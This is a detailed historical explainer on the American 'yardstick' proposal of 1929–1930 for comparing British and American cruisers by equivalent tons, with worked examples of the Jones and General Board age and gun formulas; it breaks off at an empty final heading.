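# The Anglo-American naval yardstick of 1929–1930

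## What was the yardstick, and what quarrel was it meant to settle?

The yardstick was a formula that the American government proposed in April 1929 for comparing warships by "equivalent tons", calculated as a ship's displacement multiplied by factors for its age and, in some versions, its guns. It was meant to settle a quarrel with Britain over cruisers. Both governments said they accepted equality, but they could not agree on what would count as equal.

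A cruiser was a fast warship, smaller than a battleship and larger than a destroyer. Cruisers had two jobs. With the battle fleet, they scouted ahead and kept enemy destroyers away from the battleships. Away from the fleet, they escorted convoys, patrolled shipping lanes and hunted enemy merchant ships, often alone. American naval officers drew this distinction throughout their testimony in the U.S. Senate's *London Naval Treaty of 1930* (1930), an abstract of hearings on the treaty that eventually followed, because the two jobs favoured different ships. A small cruiser with quick-firing guns did well enough under the protection of battleships, but a cruiser on its own had to fight or outrun whatever it met.

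### What the Washington treaty left open

The rules in force came from the Washington treaty of 1922. Braisted's 1991 lecture, *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*, summarises its terms. The treaty held the battle fleets and aircraft carriers of Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy to the ratio 5:5:3:1.66:1.66, measured in standard tons, which exclude the weight of fuel and reserve boiler water. It limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but did not limit how many cruisers, destroyers or submarines a country could build.

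The maximum soon became the usual size. By the middle of 1927 the British Empire had thirteen ships of this type under construction, Japan had eight under construction or planned, and the United States had laid down two of the eight Congress had authorised in 1924. In the later argument these ships were called heavy cruisers, or 8-inch cruisers. Light cruisers carried guns of about 6 inches.

The treaty's clause on bases also mattered a good deal to the cruiser question. To win Japan's consent to the lower ratio, the United States gave up the right to fortify new positions or add naval bases in the Pacific outside Alaska, Hawaii and the Panama Canal. An American force sailing to the Philippines, then an American possession, would therefore have to carry most of what it needed.

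### Why equal tonnage did not settle the matter

After the First World War, American naval officers wanted parity, or equal naval strength, with the British Empire. They planned for possible war with Britain in the Atlantic and Japan in the western Pacific. The General Board, a panel of senior officers that advised the Secretary of the Navy, pressed hardest for parity. The board thought Britain would remain the greater sea power even if the two navies were equal, because it had a worldwide chain of bases and about five times as many large merchant ships suitable for conversion into cruisers as the United States.

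The Admiralty, the department that ran the Royal Navy, measured its needs by the number of ships, because Britain had to patrol shipping routes across the world and a large ship could still be in only one place at a time. As Braisted puts it, the Admiralty wanted "more not larger ships". British cruisers could also manage with a shorter range because they could refuel often at bases along the routes.

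American officers started from the opposite facts. Rear Admiral Hilary P. Jones, a former commander-in-chief of the United States Fleet and the navy's recognised authority on arms limitation, told the senators in 1930 that a war in the western Pacific would oblige the navy to keep open 6,000 miles of communications west of Hawaii. He wanted ships with endurance, offensive power and as much protection as the treaty allowed, which in practice meant 10,000-ton cruisers with 8-inch guns. Rear Admiral J. M. Reeves, a member of the General Board, added that a 6-inch shell strikes as hard from a merchant ship as from a cruiser, so if navies built only 6-inch cruisers, every armed merchant ship would gain in value. Britain had far more of those than anyone else. Both men were testifying against a treaty they disliked, but the argument was already old, and it explains why American officers did not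 regard a British proposal to restrict heavy cruisers as disarmament.

To see the difficulty, suppose that both navies accept a limit of 300,000 tons. The United States can then build thirty heavy cruisers. If Britain insists on seventy ships, they must average under 4,300 tons, less than half the size of the American ones. If the limit is raised to 600,000 tons, Britain can have its seventy ships at about 8,600 tons each, but the United States can build sixty heavy cruisers, and the treaty limits hardly anybody. Admiral William V. Pratt, who supported the 1930 treaty and differed from most of his colleagues on cruisers, conceded to the senators that if the Americans built only 8-inch ships and the British only 6-inch ships, ton for ton, the Americans would have superiority while claiming to seek parity.

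Splitting cruisers into two classes and requiring equal tonnage in each did not help much either, since it would push each navy to build the ships that suited the other. The General Board rejected sub-classes before the 1927 negotiations because it did not want to be obliged to build smaller, more lightly armed ships with shorter range.

The two governments also had a disagreement that no system of measurement could settle. The British based the number of ships they needed on the routes they had to cover, so it did not fall when other navies shrank. The American government held that naval needs were relative, and that a country required only what the fleets of others made necessary. According to Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, Robert Craigie, who dealt with American affairs at the Foreign Office, approved of nearly everything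 in a disarmament speech by the American President in May 1929, but not the statement that all nations agreed that naval needs were relative. A formula for comparing two fleets can help governments that accept the relative view, but it is no reason for a government with seventy patrols to fill to make do with fifty ships.

### Geneva in 1927 and the cruiser act of 1929

The first attempt to extend the Washington limits to cruisers failed. The United States, Britain and Japan met at Geneva from 20 June to 4 August 1927 at the invitation of President Calvin Coolidge. France and Italy declined. The American delegates were Jones and Hugh Gibson, a career diplomat and ambassador to Belgium.

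Gibson opened by proposing 250,000 to 300,000 tons of cruisers each for Britain and the United States, and 150,000 to 180,000 for Japan. The British proposed two classes of cruiser, with a strict limit on the heavy class. Jones calculated that their claim to seventy or seventy-five cruisers would come to 600,000 tons, double the upper American figure. The Americans later conceded a ceiling of 400,000 tons, the most that the General Board would call a limit at all. Jones supposed that the United States could build twenty-five heavy cruisers within that ceiling, but Braisted thinks he was probably quite wrong.

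Even measuring tonnage caused trouble. Ships already complete in 1922 had kept their existing displacement ratings, an Admiralty spokesman told the Commons (Hansard, 1929). At Geneva the British revealed that their battleships, which they had rated in an older unit called the legend ton, came to some 604,000 standard tons. Braisted calculates that this put the British, American and Japanese battle fleets closer to a ratio of 6:5:3 than to the 5:5:3 the Americans believed they had obtained. Although the disclosure concerned battleships rather than cruisers, it did not help American confidence in British figures.

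Lord Cecil, one of the British delegates, at one point became so abusive towards Jones that Gibson threatened to walk out. Jones had stopped in London twice the previous year and heard warm assurances that Britain accepted parity. He came home "entirely outraged" and convinced that the British had misled him. It seems at least as likely that both sides had used the word "parity" sincerely but meant different things by it.

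Two developments after Geneva worsened the dispute. In 1928 the British and French governments tentatively agreed to limit heavy cruisers strictly but leave smaller cruisers, with guns of 6 inches or less, unlimited. The General Board found this "totally unacceptable", and the State Department objected that it would leave a large class of effective fighting ships unrestricted. Meanwhile, Congress enlarged the American building programme with the cruiser act of February 1929, which left the United States with thirty-three cruisers built, building or authorised. Twenty-three of these were heavy cruisers, eight authorised in 1924 and fifteen new.

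The total came to just over 300,000 tons, roughly what the Americans had proposed at Geneva, so Congress had authorised the fleet that the delegation had failed to get the British to accept. Many of these ships had not yet been built, however, and Price (1989), in *A Study of the General Board of the U.S. Navy, 1929-1933*, notes a clause that allowed the President to suspend construction if the powers agreed on further limitation.

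By then the British government was showing signs of softening its position. In a speech in January 1929, Sir Austen Chamberlain, the Foreign Secretary, hinted that Britain might grant the United States naval equality, which it had never conceded to another nation. In private he was less sure. Fanning (1994), in *Peace and Disarmament*, quotes a letter of February 1929 in which Chamberlain admitted to his ambassador in Washington that he had had no policy since the breakdown at Geneva.

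### From Hughes's request to Gibson's speech

In the summer of 1921, eight years before the quarrel, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes asked the General Board for a "yardstick" by which to govern naval limitation. He was preparing for the Washington conference. Two weeks earlier, the navy's civilian leadership had asked the board what constituted a "naval unit" and what a fair relation between the five navies would be. The board answered with a series of reports on the strength the United States required. Hughes set its totals aside and proposed that everyone stop building battleships at about half the level the board had wanted. He used plain tonnage as his measure, which worked tolerably well for battleships.

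The idea came back in February 1929, the month of the cruiser act, at a meeting between State Department officials and naval officers. Jones suggested that a formula might fix "a strategic value for lighter cruisers armed with six inch guns", with the 10,000-ton, 8-inch cruiser as the standard of comparison. Braisted explains that this was attractive because, if a ton of light cruiser counted for less than a ton of heavy cruiser, the new American programme and the existing British fleet might both fit under the 300,000-ton ceiling of 1927 without either navy giving up much. Curtis Wilbur, the outgoing Secretary of the Navy, apparently did not know of the discussion, since at about the same time he was advising the State Department to make no new commitments on naval limitation until 1931.

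Herbert Hoover, an engineer and former Commerce Secretary who disliked military men and military solutions, became President in March. His Secretary of State was Henry L. Stimson, a lawyer who had just been governor of the Philippines. Coolidge told Hoover he doubted "much headway can be made with any discussion of parity", but Hoover went ahead anyway. Gibson, an old friend of Hoover's from the wartime relief of Belgium, came to stay at the White House, where they discussed disarmament after morning games of medicine ball. Fanning says they built their proposals on the February meeting.

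Gibson delivered the result at Geneva on 22 April 1929, before the Preparatory Commission, a League of Nations body that had been trying since 1926 to draft a general disarmament treaty. The speech is more guarded than its reputation suggests, as the full text beneath the transcript of Hoover's *The President's News Conference* (1929) shows. Gibson began by repeating the American preference for plain tonnage limits by category of ship. He admitted that tonnage was not "an exact and scientific gage of strategic strength" but praised it as simple. He then made two concessions. The United States would take as a basis for discussion a French scheme that gave each country a total tonnage, divided among categories, with some freedom to shift tonnage between them. It would also consider "a method of estimating equivalent naval values" that counted more than displacement. He said a formula for equivalent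 tonnage might include factors such as "age, unit displacement, and caliber of guns".

Gibson offered no equation or values in the speech, and he did not use the word "yardstick". He mentioned only age, displacement and calibre as factors, though Price also lists speed and Fanning thinks it may have been one. He spent far more time on the need to talk of reduction and not just limitation, the recent pact in which the powers had renounced war, and the claim that naval needs were relative. Near the end he said that his government had always felt that "we need no exact balance of ships and guns". That fits awkwardly with an offer to calculate equivalents, and it suggests that Gibson, at least, thought of the formula chiefly as a way to get people talking.

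Hoover said much the same to reporters the next day, on condition that they not quote him. He said tonnage was only one of five or six factors in naval strength, and there could be no general agreement on tonnage alone. He denied proposing a compromise, saying that when discussions along one line come to an end, "an entirely new base enables progress to be made". Parity itself was not under discussion, because the American government had always insisted on it.

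### The reception

Lord Cushendun, the British delegate, replied at once that he agreed completely with Gibson, according to the Daily Telegraph (Napier) (1929), a New Zealand newspaper. His reply was less spontaneous than it looked, because Gibson and a colleague had met Craigie in secret beforehand, and the State Department had given the British ambassador a memorandum two days before the speech. But the enthusiasm in Britain was real. British Official Wireless' *Mr Gibson's Statement*, a dispatch from London, reported a unanimous welcome in the press and satisfaction in official circles. The Spectator's *Fresh Hope for Naval Disarmament* predicted that people would remember the speech as the turning-point in the commission's work.

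Chamberlain's statement in the Commons on 24 April, in Hansard (1929), is the most careful British response. He said that the two countries had never differed over the relative strength of their navies, but had differed over how to categorize warships. He welcomed Gibson's "new criteria" because they allowed flexibility in fitting agreed strengths to different circumstances. Joseph Kenworthy, a Labour member and former naval officer, complained that the answer contained "nothing definite as to acceptance". He was right that Chamberlain had welcomed a method without committing to any quantities, though Gibson had not specified any either. On the same day Stanley Baldwin, the Conservative Prime Minister, told Frank Kellogg, Stimson's predecessor, that he thought the two governments could reach an agreement with a yardstick formula.

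It seems very unlikely that a finished formula with agreed American values existed at this point, though there may have been a sketch. When Craigie pressed him in private, Gibson said that a formula was "ready in the President's safe". But Admiral Jones, who was with the delegation in Geneva, wrote to a fellow officer on 28 April that the proposal was "a mess" and merely a method of approach, with no quantities in it. Hall's account of the following weeks supports Jones, since on 6 June Hoover and Stimson were still saying that they would try to produce the yardstick from data the Navy Department had assembled.

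The commission never examined the formula. TIME, the American news magazine, reported in May that the delegates had adjourned without debating it and that neither Britain nor Japan had asked to see it, although Gibson was ready to show it in confidence to any government that asked. The story makes the proposal sound like a failure, but Gibson's telegram on the last day's session, *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Gibson) to the Secretary of State*, gives a different impression. The Japanese delegate, Sato, asked the commission to postpone the naval clauses until the interested governments had completed detailed studies of the American suggestion, and Cushendun seconded him. Postponement suited the British in any case, because a general election was due at the end of the month.

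Hoover introduced the word "yardstick" to a wide public on 30 May, in a speech at Arlington National Cemetery. On the same day, British voters turned Baldwin out. Ramsay MacDonald, who had been Labour Prime Minister for some months in 1924, took office again in June without a majority in the Commons. He wanted disarmament but was also something of a nationalist. Earlier that year he had written to an American socialist that he would do nothing if the United States built until its ships "packed the Atlantic from New York to Southampton", and had blamed the Americans as much as the British for the failure at Geneva. Hoover's new ambassador, Charles G. Dawes, who had been Coolidge's Vice President, reached England on 14 June. He and MacDonald began the private talks in which the two governments tried to apply the formula.

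### Who thought of it?

The press gave Hoover the credit. At the time of the speech, TIME called Gibson a "sprightly pawn" moved by the President, and about two weeks later it said Hoover had "personally devised" the formula, including its algebra. Hall also treats the speech as Hoover's initiative. Price goes further, writing that the President developed the approach himself and that Gibson spoke without the advice or consent of the General Board or anyone in the Navy Department.

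When Stimson complained to Jones about the yardstick in February 1930, the admiral replied that he might have originated it. Braisted, who records the claim and has read the navy's papers closely, concludes that Jones "probably did not invent" it, though his flexibility and prestige helped to get it adopted. Fanning credits Hoover and Gibson with shaping the proposal and the February 1929 meeting with providing its substance. He is puzzled that Jones raised no objection that February to an idea he was calling a mess by the end of April.

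These accounts conflict less than they appear to. Price is right about the General Board, which Braisted agrees had no warning of the speech. He overstates the case when he extends this to the whole Navy Department, unless a retired admiral and the serving officers at the February meeting don't count as part of it. TIME's version is the weakest because it assumes that Hoover had an equation, and the evidence for one is Gibson's remark about the safe. Jones's change of tone also makes some sense. He had suggested a rate of exchange between light and heavy cruisers for two particular building programmes, whereas Gibson offered the commission a general method that also took in age and size, without figures.

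Probably no one person invented the idea. Hughes had asked for a yardstick eight years before. Fanning notes that in June 1928, well before Jones spoke up at the State Department, Sir Charles Madden, the professional head of the Royal Navy, told the British Cabinet that nobody could devise a precise formula that would apply equally to all navies. Madden probably would not have said this unless the possibility had come up. Hoover's contribution was to turn an idea that naval staffs already knew, and mostly distrusted, into official government policy. Price records that on 14 June 1929 Hoover told his Secretary of the Navy, Charles F. Adams, to go back to Jones and ask him in confidence to devise an actual equation.

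## How did the formulas turn a ship into equivalent tons?

American naval officers produced two formulas in the summer of 1929, one by Jones in June and one by the General Board in August. Both multiplied a cruiser's displacement by a fraction for its age, and Jones's also multiplied it by a fraction for the calibre of its guns. The two navies would have parity if their cruisers added up to the same number of equivalent tons. Nearly all the difficulty lies in choosing the fractions.

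### The design in Stimson's telegrams

Hoover chose the factors before anyone wrote an equation. According to Price, when Hoover sent Adams to Jones in June, he asked for one yardstick based on categories of warship and another based on displacement, age and gun calibre. He also wanted to know how many cruisers would "exactly" constitute parity. Jones replied on 20 June with an equation but did not give an exact number of cruisers.

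Three weeks later Stimson offered MacDonald the same three factors, without Jones's equation. His telegram of 11 July is in the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Great Britain (Dawes)* (1929). Stimson wrote that protection, speed, habitability and the like were "entirely relative to the other factors" and needed no special consideration. He did not explain the phrase, but he probably meant that a ship's displacement already includes the weight of its armour and engines, so a separate factor would count that weight twice. Price considers speed and armour too important to leave out, though he grants that a shorter list made the formula easier to accept. Stimson did not expect "a mathematical nicety". He thought that once the two governments had agreed on the factors, their naval experts could quickly settle how much weight to give each one, and that the weights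 might differ between cruisers, destroyers and submarines.

At this stage the yardstick was meant both to compare ships within a category and to set the rate at which a government could move tonnage from one category to another, say from destroyers to cruisers. Stimson had asked the navy about comparing smaller craft with larger ones two days before, and the General Board answered on 13 July that it was not "practicable" to compare the fighting value of one class of warship with that of another. When Stimson next summarised what the two governments had agreed, he mentioned only comparison within categories, possibly because of the board's answer.

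That summary came in a second telegram, which Stimson sent a few days before Dawes and Gibson met MacDonald on 29 July. The U.S. State Department published it in the same series, again as *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Great Britain (Dawes)*, and it is the fullest statement of the design. The new 10,000-ton cruiser with 8-inch guns would be the standard and count in full, while every other cruiser would count at a discount. Navies would scrap cruisers at 20 years of age, destroyers at 16 and submarines at 13. The two governments would compare their fleets as they would stand in 1936.

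Stimson said the later date would "better accommodate the British situation". He presumably meant that many British cruisers dated from the war and would reach the age limit by 1936, so Britain could reach a lower total largely by waiting. The date also suited the Americans, whose modern cruiser force in the summer of 1929 consisted of ten light cruisers. The heavy cruisers that Congress had authorised would not have counted in a comparison of ships afloat.

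Stimson hoped that the formula would give each fleet a "theoretical tonnage" of between 200,000 and 250,000 tons in 1936. He told Dawes that rough calculations, which allowed for age, guns, scrapping and the cancellation of five British cruisers, gave totals of about that size. He must have used some set of discounts, perhaps Jones's, but he did not include them. If the British accepted his principles, he wrote, the only technical questions left would be the discounts for age and gun calibre. This was mathematically correct but less reassuring diplomatically, since the discounts would decide how many ships each country could have.

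### Jones's formula

Jones proposed

E = D × A × G

where E is the ship's "battle efficiency", D its displacement, A its age factor and G its gun factor. Since A and G are plain fractions, E comes out in tons.

For American ships, D was the displacement in standard tons, the measure that the U.S. Navy used in its own book of ship data.

The age factor starts at 1.00 when a ship enters service and falls by 0.02 each year, so a five-year-old ship has a factor of 0.90 and a 20-year-old ship has a factor of 0.60. Price's notes show that Jones took the 2 percent off the original value every year. If he had taken it off the remaining value, the factor after 20 years would be about 0.67.

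Braisted describes Jones's view of age slightly differently. He says that Jones expected cruisers to deteriorate by 50 to 60 percent over their lifetimes, and "a good deal more rapidly toward the end". But he also says that Jones put a cruiser's value after 20 years at 60 percent of the original, which is a loss of only 40 percent. Price's equation, which deducts a flat 2 percent a year, agrees with the second figure but not with the first, or with faster decay late in life. Jones may have believed that ships wore out faster as they aged but chosen a flat rate because it was simple. Or Braisted may have mixed up Jones's opinions with those of the General Board, whose formula does make ships lose value faster as they age. The calculations below use the flat 2 percent, because Price describes the actual procedure.

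Jones set the gun factor at 1.00 for 8-inch guns and 0.96 for 6-inch guns. He argued that crews could load and fire the 6-inch gun by hand so much faster that it delivered the same weight of metal as the power-operated 8-inch gun, and that it was just as effective at normal battle ranges. He warned against working out the factor from calibre alone. The ratio of calibres would give the 6-inch gun 0.75, and the ratio of shell weights only about 0.42, since a shell's weight grows roughly with the cube of its diameter.

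His discount was therefore very small. A new light cruiser of 7,000 tons would count as 6,720 equivalent tons, a reduction of 4 percent. A discount that small could do little to fit the two navies under one ceiling, which had been the attraction of the idea in February.

The gun factor also does not depend on how many guns a ship carries. A cruiser with six 6-inch guns and a cruiser with ten both have a factor of 0.96, so the extra four guns raise the ship's equivalent tonnage only by making it heavier.

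### The General Board's formula

The General Board submitted its own version on 1 August, only days after Stimson had named gun calibre as one of the three factors. The board left guns out:

E = D × A

The board had already told Adams in July that any formula should include only displacement and age, because further factors would lead to "complexity and disagreement on evaluation". Leaving out the gun factor had the same effect as setting it at 1.00, so under the board's formula a ton of light cruiser counted the same as a ton of heavy cruiser of the same age, despite their different guns.

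The board took more trouble over age. Its age factor was

A = 1 − (n − 2)(n + 7) / K

where n is the ship's age in years and K is a constant that sets how fast the value falls. At two years the first bracket is zero, so A is 1 and the ship still has its full value. As the ship gets older both brackets grow, and the loss speeds up. (For a ship less than two years old the equation gives slightly more than 1. The board presumably counted such a ship as 1.)

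Price mentions that the board supplied a table of values for A and K, but he does not print it. K for cruisers can be inferred from Braisted, who says that the board valued a cruiser at 50 percent after 20 years. With n at 20, the brackets are 18 and 27, which multiply to 486. For the loss to equal one half, K must be twice that, or 972. This figure does not come from the board's report, and the board might have used a round 1,000, which would leave 51.4 percent at 20 years, close enough to be reported as 50. It may also have used different values of K for ships with different service lives. A destroyer that fell to half its value at 16 years would need a K of 644.

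With K at 972, the two age factors compare as follows.

| Age in years | Jones | General Board (K = 972, inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 15 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Under the board's formula, a cruiser loses about 1 percent of its original value in its third year and about 4.5 percent in its twentieth. Under Jones's formula, it loses 2 percent in each of those years. The board's formula gives a ship a higher value than Jones's until the ship is a little over 15 years old, and a lower value after that.

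Under both curves, a cruiser keeps at least half its value until it turns 20, when the scrapping rule removes it from the count. The scrapping age therefore mattered at least as much as the shape of the curve for a navy with many old ships.

### Two cruisers in 1936

The difference between the formulas is easier to see with actual ships, such as an American Omaha-class cruiser and a British D-class cruiser as they would be in 1936.

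The ten Omahas were the only modern American cruisers in the summer of 1929. Price notes that they were complete by 1924, which makes them about 12 years old in 1936. He gives them 7,500 tons each, which looks like a slip. A U.S. Naval Institute article (1939) lists the Detroit, one of the class, at 7,050 tons with ten 6-inch guns. The lower figure also fits the 315,500-ton fleet that Price says the General Board proposed in September 1929. Twenty-one heavy cruisers at 10,000 tons, ten Omahas at 7,050 and 35,000 tons of new light cruisers add up to exactly that total.

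The D class were small British cruisers with six 6-inch guns, which entered service between 1918 and 1922. The example assumes 4,850 tons and an age of 18, which fits the earliest of them. The tonnage is less certain than the American figure because British ships of that age still had their old displacement ratings. In a question recorded in Hansard, Sir Cyril Cobb assumed that converting those ratings to standard tons would make older ships considerably lighter on paper, the opposite of what had happened with the battleships. A 5 percent error in the displacement would change the ship's value by 5 percent, or about 150 equivalent tons.

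For the Omaha, Jones's age factor is 1 − (12 × 0.02), or 0.76. Multiplying 7,050 by 0.76 and then by 0.96 gives 5,144 equivalent tons. In the board's formula, the bracketed terms are 10 and 19. Their product, 190, divided by 972 gives a loss of 0.195, so the age factor is 0.805 and the ship counts as 5,672 equivalent tons.

For the D-class cruiser, Jones's age factor is 0.64, so the ship counts as 4,850 × 0.64 × 0.96 = 2,980 equivalent tons. The board's brackets are 16 and 25, which multiply to 400. The resulting loss is 0.412, which leaves an age factor of 0.588 and a total of 2,854 equivalent tons.

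| Ship in 1936 | Displacement | Age | Equivalent tons, Jones | Equivalent tons, General Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omaha class | 7,050 | 12 | 5,144 | 5,672 |
| D class | 4,850 | 18 | 2,980 | 2,854 |

One Omaha equals 1.45 British D-class cruisers by plain tonnage, 1.73 under Jones's formula and 1.99 under the board's. Both formulas widen the American ship's advantage because it is six years younger. The board's widens it a good deal more because the Omaha, at 12 years, is still on the gentle part of the board's curve, while the D-class cruiser is well into the steep part. The guess about K makes little difference here, since the ratio would be 1.96 with K at 1,000.

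The gun factor does not affect these ratios because both ships have 6-inch guns. It matters only when one is compared with a heavy cruiser. The Pensacola, one of the first American heavy cruisers, entered service early in 1930 and would be six years old in 1936. Counted at the full 10,000 tons the treaty allowed, it would be worth 8,800 equivalent tons under Jones's formula and 9,465 under the board's. It would equal about three D-class cruisers by Jones's formula and about three and a third by the board's, compared with just over two by plain tonnage.

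In a negotiation over limits, the board's formula was the worse one for the United States, because it rates the American light cruiser higher and the British one lower. A ship's equivalent tons count against its country's allowance, so a government wants its own ships rated low and the other side's rated high.

If Britain kept ten of these D-class cruisers, the United States would be entitled to 29,800 equivalent tons under Jones's formula and about 28,500 under the board's. Ten Omahas would use up 51,440 equivalent tons of the American allowance under Jones's formula and 56,720 under the board's. The Pensacola also counts for fewer equivalent tons under Jones's formula. For all three ships, Jones's formula therefore supported a larger American fleet than the board's did. There is no sign that the board noticed or intended this.

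The result depends heavily on the ages of the ships. Once the gun factor is included, Jones rates a British light cruiser higher than the board does only if the ship is at least about 17 years old. A D-class cruiser from 1922 would be 14 in 1936 and would count as 3,352 equivalent tons under Jones's formula but 3,593 under the board's, so for this ship the board's formula helps the American claim. Nobody could tell which government a formula would help without applying it to both navy lists, and changing the comparison date by a few years could alter the answer.

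### Was there a British formula?

The Americans expected the British to produce a yardstick of their own. Price says that Dawes took an agenda to London for developing one. Stimson would work out a yardstick with his naval advisers and try to persuade Britain and Japan to do the same. The governments would then compare the three and look for a version that satisfied everyone. In his telegram of 11 July, Stimson offered either to send a naval expert or to exchange views on the weight each factor should have.

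The published American telegrams of that summer and the histories by Price and Braisted do not seem to contain a British formula, though the Admiralty's files may. But remarks by MacDonald and his advisers at the time suggest that they were waiting for the American version. In a letter of 18 July, which the U.S. State Department also published, MacDonald wrote that "we can do little now without the yardstick which I hope is being hurried".

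MacDonald's request for the formula is a little odd if the British already had a copy. TIME had reported in May that William Bridgeman, First Lord of the Admiralty in Baldwin's government, had received the American formula from the naval experts at Geneva and would have to give an opinion on it to the Committee of Imperial Defence, which advised the Cabinet. If the report was true, Bridgeman probably got only a description of the method, because a complete formula would have stayed at the Admiralty when the government changed in June, and MacDonald would not have needed to ask for it. The Americans did not supply the numerical values later in the summer either. Braisted says that Jones and the board applied their yardsticks but kept the values from the British, who therefore had no equation to criticise or amend.

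*The Ambassador in Great Britain (Dawes) to the Secretary of State*, sent early in August, includes a message in which Gibson explained that MacDonald was new to the subject and relied on the Admiralty for his figures. The Admiralty had little reason to supply a formula as well, since it started from the number of cruisers it needed rather than from a comparison with the American fleet.

The British did have rules about age that could have supplied part of a formula, and one of them matched Stimson's proposal. A. V. Alexander, MacDonald's First Lord, told the Commons in February 1930 that a cruiser's life could be taken as 20 years from completion (Hansard, 1930). Bridgeman had explained in 1927 that the Admiralty raised the figure from 15 years in 1925 to save money, hoping that most of the ships would last that long in service or in reserve (Hansard, 1927). It was not based on how long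 cruisers stayed useful in battle. A few months after he spoke, at the Geneva conference, the British proposed 24 years for 8-inch cruisers.

Another British rule would have changed the count if the yardstick had included it. In Hansard (1924), an Admiralty spokesman said experience had shown that one year of war service was equal to two years of peace for light cruisers. Neither American formula allowed for this. A British cruiser that entered service at the start of 1917 and served until the armistice would be 19 by the calendar at the start of 1936, and would still count for more than half its tonnage under either formula. Under the Admiralty's 1924 rule, it would be nearly 21 and would already have been scrapped.

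## Can a cruiser's fighting strength be captured by tonnage, age and guns?

In its July 1929 answer to Stimson, which Price summarises, the General Board said it was "highly improbable" that anyone could accurately compute the combat value of even a single ship. It called the comparison of different classes of warship "unsound in principle". The board argued that a navy's strength was not simply the sum of its ships' strengths, because it depended on the tasks the navy gave to each class. A destroyer that drives torpedo craft away from a battleship, for example, is worth more to the fleet than one would judge from its guns, and worth less if there is no battleship to protect. The board warned that Stimson's idea would leave the United States in "hopeless inferiority".

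The board's warning that a computation would favour Britain does not follow from the rest of its argument, because if nobody can compute a ship's value, the board could not know this. Presumably it was thinking about which government would make better use of errors in the result.

The board was objecting only to comparisons between classes, which the two governments dropped by the end of July. But its reasoning also applies within the cruiser class, because a cruiser that screens a battle fleet has a different task from one that escorts a convoy alone. Rear Admiral John V. Chase, a board member, applied it this way when he testified in 1930. According to the U.S. Senate abstract, he said that identical ships would not serve two navies equally well if the navies worked under different conditions, and that fighting strength was "not susceptible of exact computation". He wanted to give each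 country the same tonnage and let it build whatever it liked, up to a maximum ship size and gun calibre.

The board also objected that the age and gun factors were subjective, since the result depended on the values people chose for them. Braisted reports that it considered tonnage by category the most dependable measure, age at least easy to understand, and a formula combining tonnage, age and gun calibre the least desirable. The factors were subjective, but using tonnage alone also involves a choice, because it counts a ton of worn-out cruiser as equal to a ton of new one, which nobody believed. The real advantage of tonnage was that the governments had agreed on a definition of it in 1922.

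Stimson reasonably replied that the yardstick did not need to be "a mathematical nicety". In the second of his July telegrams, published by the U.S. State Department, he wrote that settling the discounts for age and guns would take "a spirit of compromise". MacDonald agreed that the two governments should not let technical points override the larger public issues. On this view, a formula only had to be accurate enough that neither side felt cheated.

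The newspaper report *Dawes' Naval "Yardstick"* quotes Dawes as saying that naval experts could certainly define the fighting strength of ships. But he would expect a joint commission of experts from several countries to fail to agree.

Admiral Pratt offered a naval version of Stimson's reply. He distinguished a navy's strength "in the broad", which includes trade routes and other things that nobody can measure, from its fleet's strength in combat, which he thought could be measured with reasonable accuracy. If he was right, the board's argument about tasks was a reason to narrow the question but not to give up on measurement.

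How much this helps depends on how rough the estimates are. The experts' opinions on the gun factor covered nearly the whole range from 0 to 1. If they had all fallen between 0.9 and 1, splitting the difference would have required only a small concession from either side.

### Estimates from zero to 0.96

Rear Admiral Andrew Long of the General Board put the lowest value on the 6-inch cruiser. In November 1928 he told the House Naval Affairs Committee that he did not want 10,000-ton cruisers with 6-inch guns because one of them might meet a cruiser of the same size with 8-inch guns, and then, in words that Fanning quotes, "its chances of victory would be zero". Long was arguing for a building programme and probably did not mean this as a careful estimate, but taken literally, it gives the 6-inch ship no value in a duel.

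Seven months later Jones put the same factor at 0.96. This is odd, because he was the navy's best-known champion of the heavy cruiser and told the senators in 1930 that it was "far superior" for work in distant waters. Part of the explanation is that his figure applied to normal battle ranges.

The figure also helped the American case, because Britain had far more light cruisers than the United States. Ignoring age, suppose Britain's light cruisers outweigh America's by 100,000 tons. Raising the gun factor from 0.75, the ratio of the calibres, to 0.96 then entitles the United States to another 21,000 equivalent tons, enough for two new heavy cruisers.

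MacDonald's opinions suited his side just as well. His Admiralty wanted large numbers of small cruisers, and he told Dawes that large cruisers were "worth almost an infinity of smaller craft". In a more sober estimate, he thought one large cruiser equalled between two and a half and four and a half small ones. If the small ones were D-class cruisers of 4,850 tons and the same age as the large one, that implies a gun factor between 0.82 and 0.46. Both men may have been sincere, but each gave a low relative value to the type of ship his own navy wanted.

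### What the experts told the American delegation

The American delegates to the London conference heard the arguments on both sides in January 1930. Captain W. W. Smyth of the Bureau of Ordnance, the navy's gunnery department, relied most on data. He supported a recent study in favour of the 8-inch gun, which drew on standard test scores and on "fire-effect tables" from the Naval War College. The college's archive describes a later edition, the Naval War College's *Red Fire Effects Tables* (1933), as giving the effects of single guns for students to use in their work. ("Red" was the American code name for Britain.)

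The college was an influential source. Friedman (2018), in *Winning a Future War*, calls it the navy's primary think tank for much of the interwar period and argues that its war games did much to prepare the navy for the war in the Pacific. But a table of what one gun does cannot give the value of a whole ship without the range, the target and the number of guns. Smyth went through salvo patterns, armour and the percentage of hits at various ranges. Fanning doubts that any of the delegates understood much of this, except perhaps Stimson and Senator David Reed.

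Captain A. H. Van Keuren, the navy's chief of ship design, called the heavy cruiser "an artificial type" that broke "all tenets of good design", because the General Board had given up protection to get speed and 8-inch guns. Harry Yarnell, chief of the Bureau of Engineering, agreed that the 8-inch gun was too large for the ship. He wanted a 10,000-ton cruiser with twelve 6-inch guns, which he thought could also carry enough armour to keep out 6-inch shells.

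Jones answered that afternoon that the United States needed "cruisers of long range and greater power of survival", by which he meant the ships that Van Keuren had just called badly protected. Van Keuren seems to have been thinking about a shell hitting the ship, and Jones about a ship alone, thousands of miles from a dockyard, meeting a stronger enemy.

The experts had different 6-inch guns in mind. According to Fanning, the General Board compared the 8-inch gun with the 6-inch gun of the Omaha class, an older weapon whose crews loaded the powder in bags. Pratt compared it with a newly developed 6-inch gun, mounted in threes. Many officers accepted by then that the new gun fired faster, but the General Board did not. A gun factor that depended only on calibre would have given both 6-inch guns the same value.

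### Weight of fire

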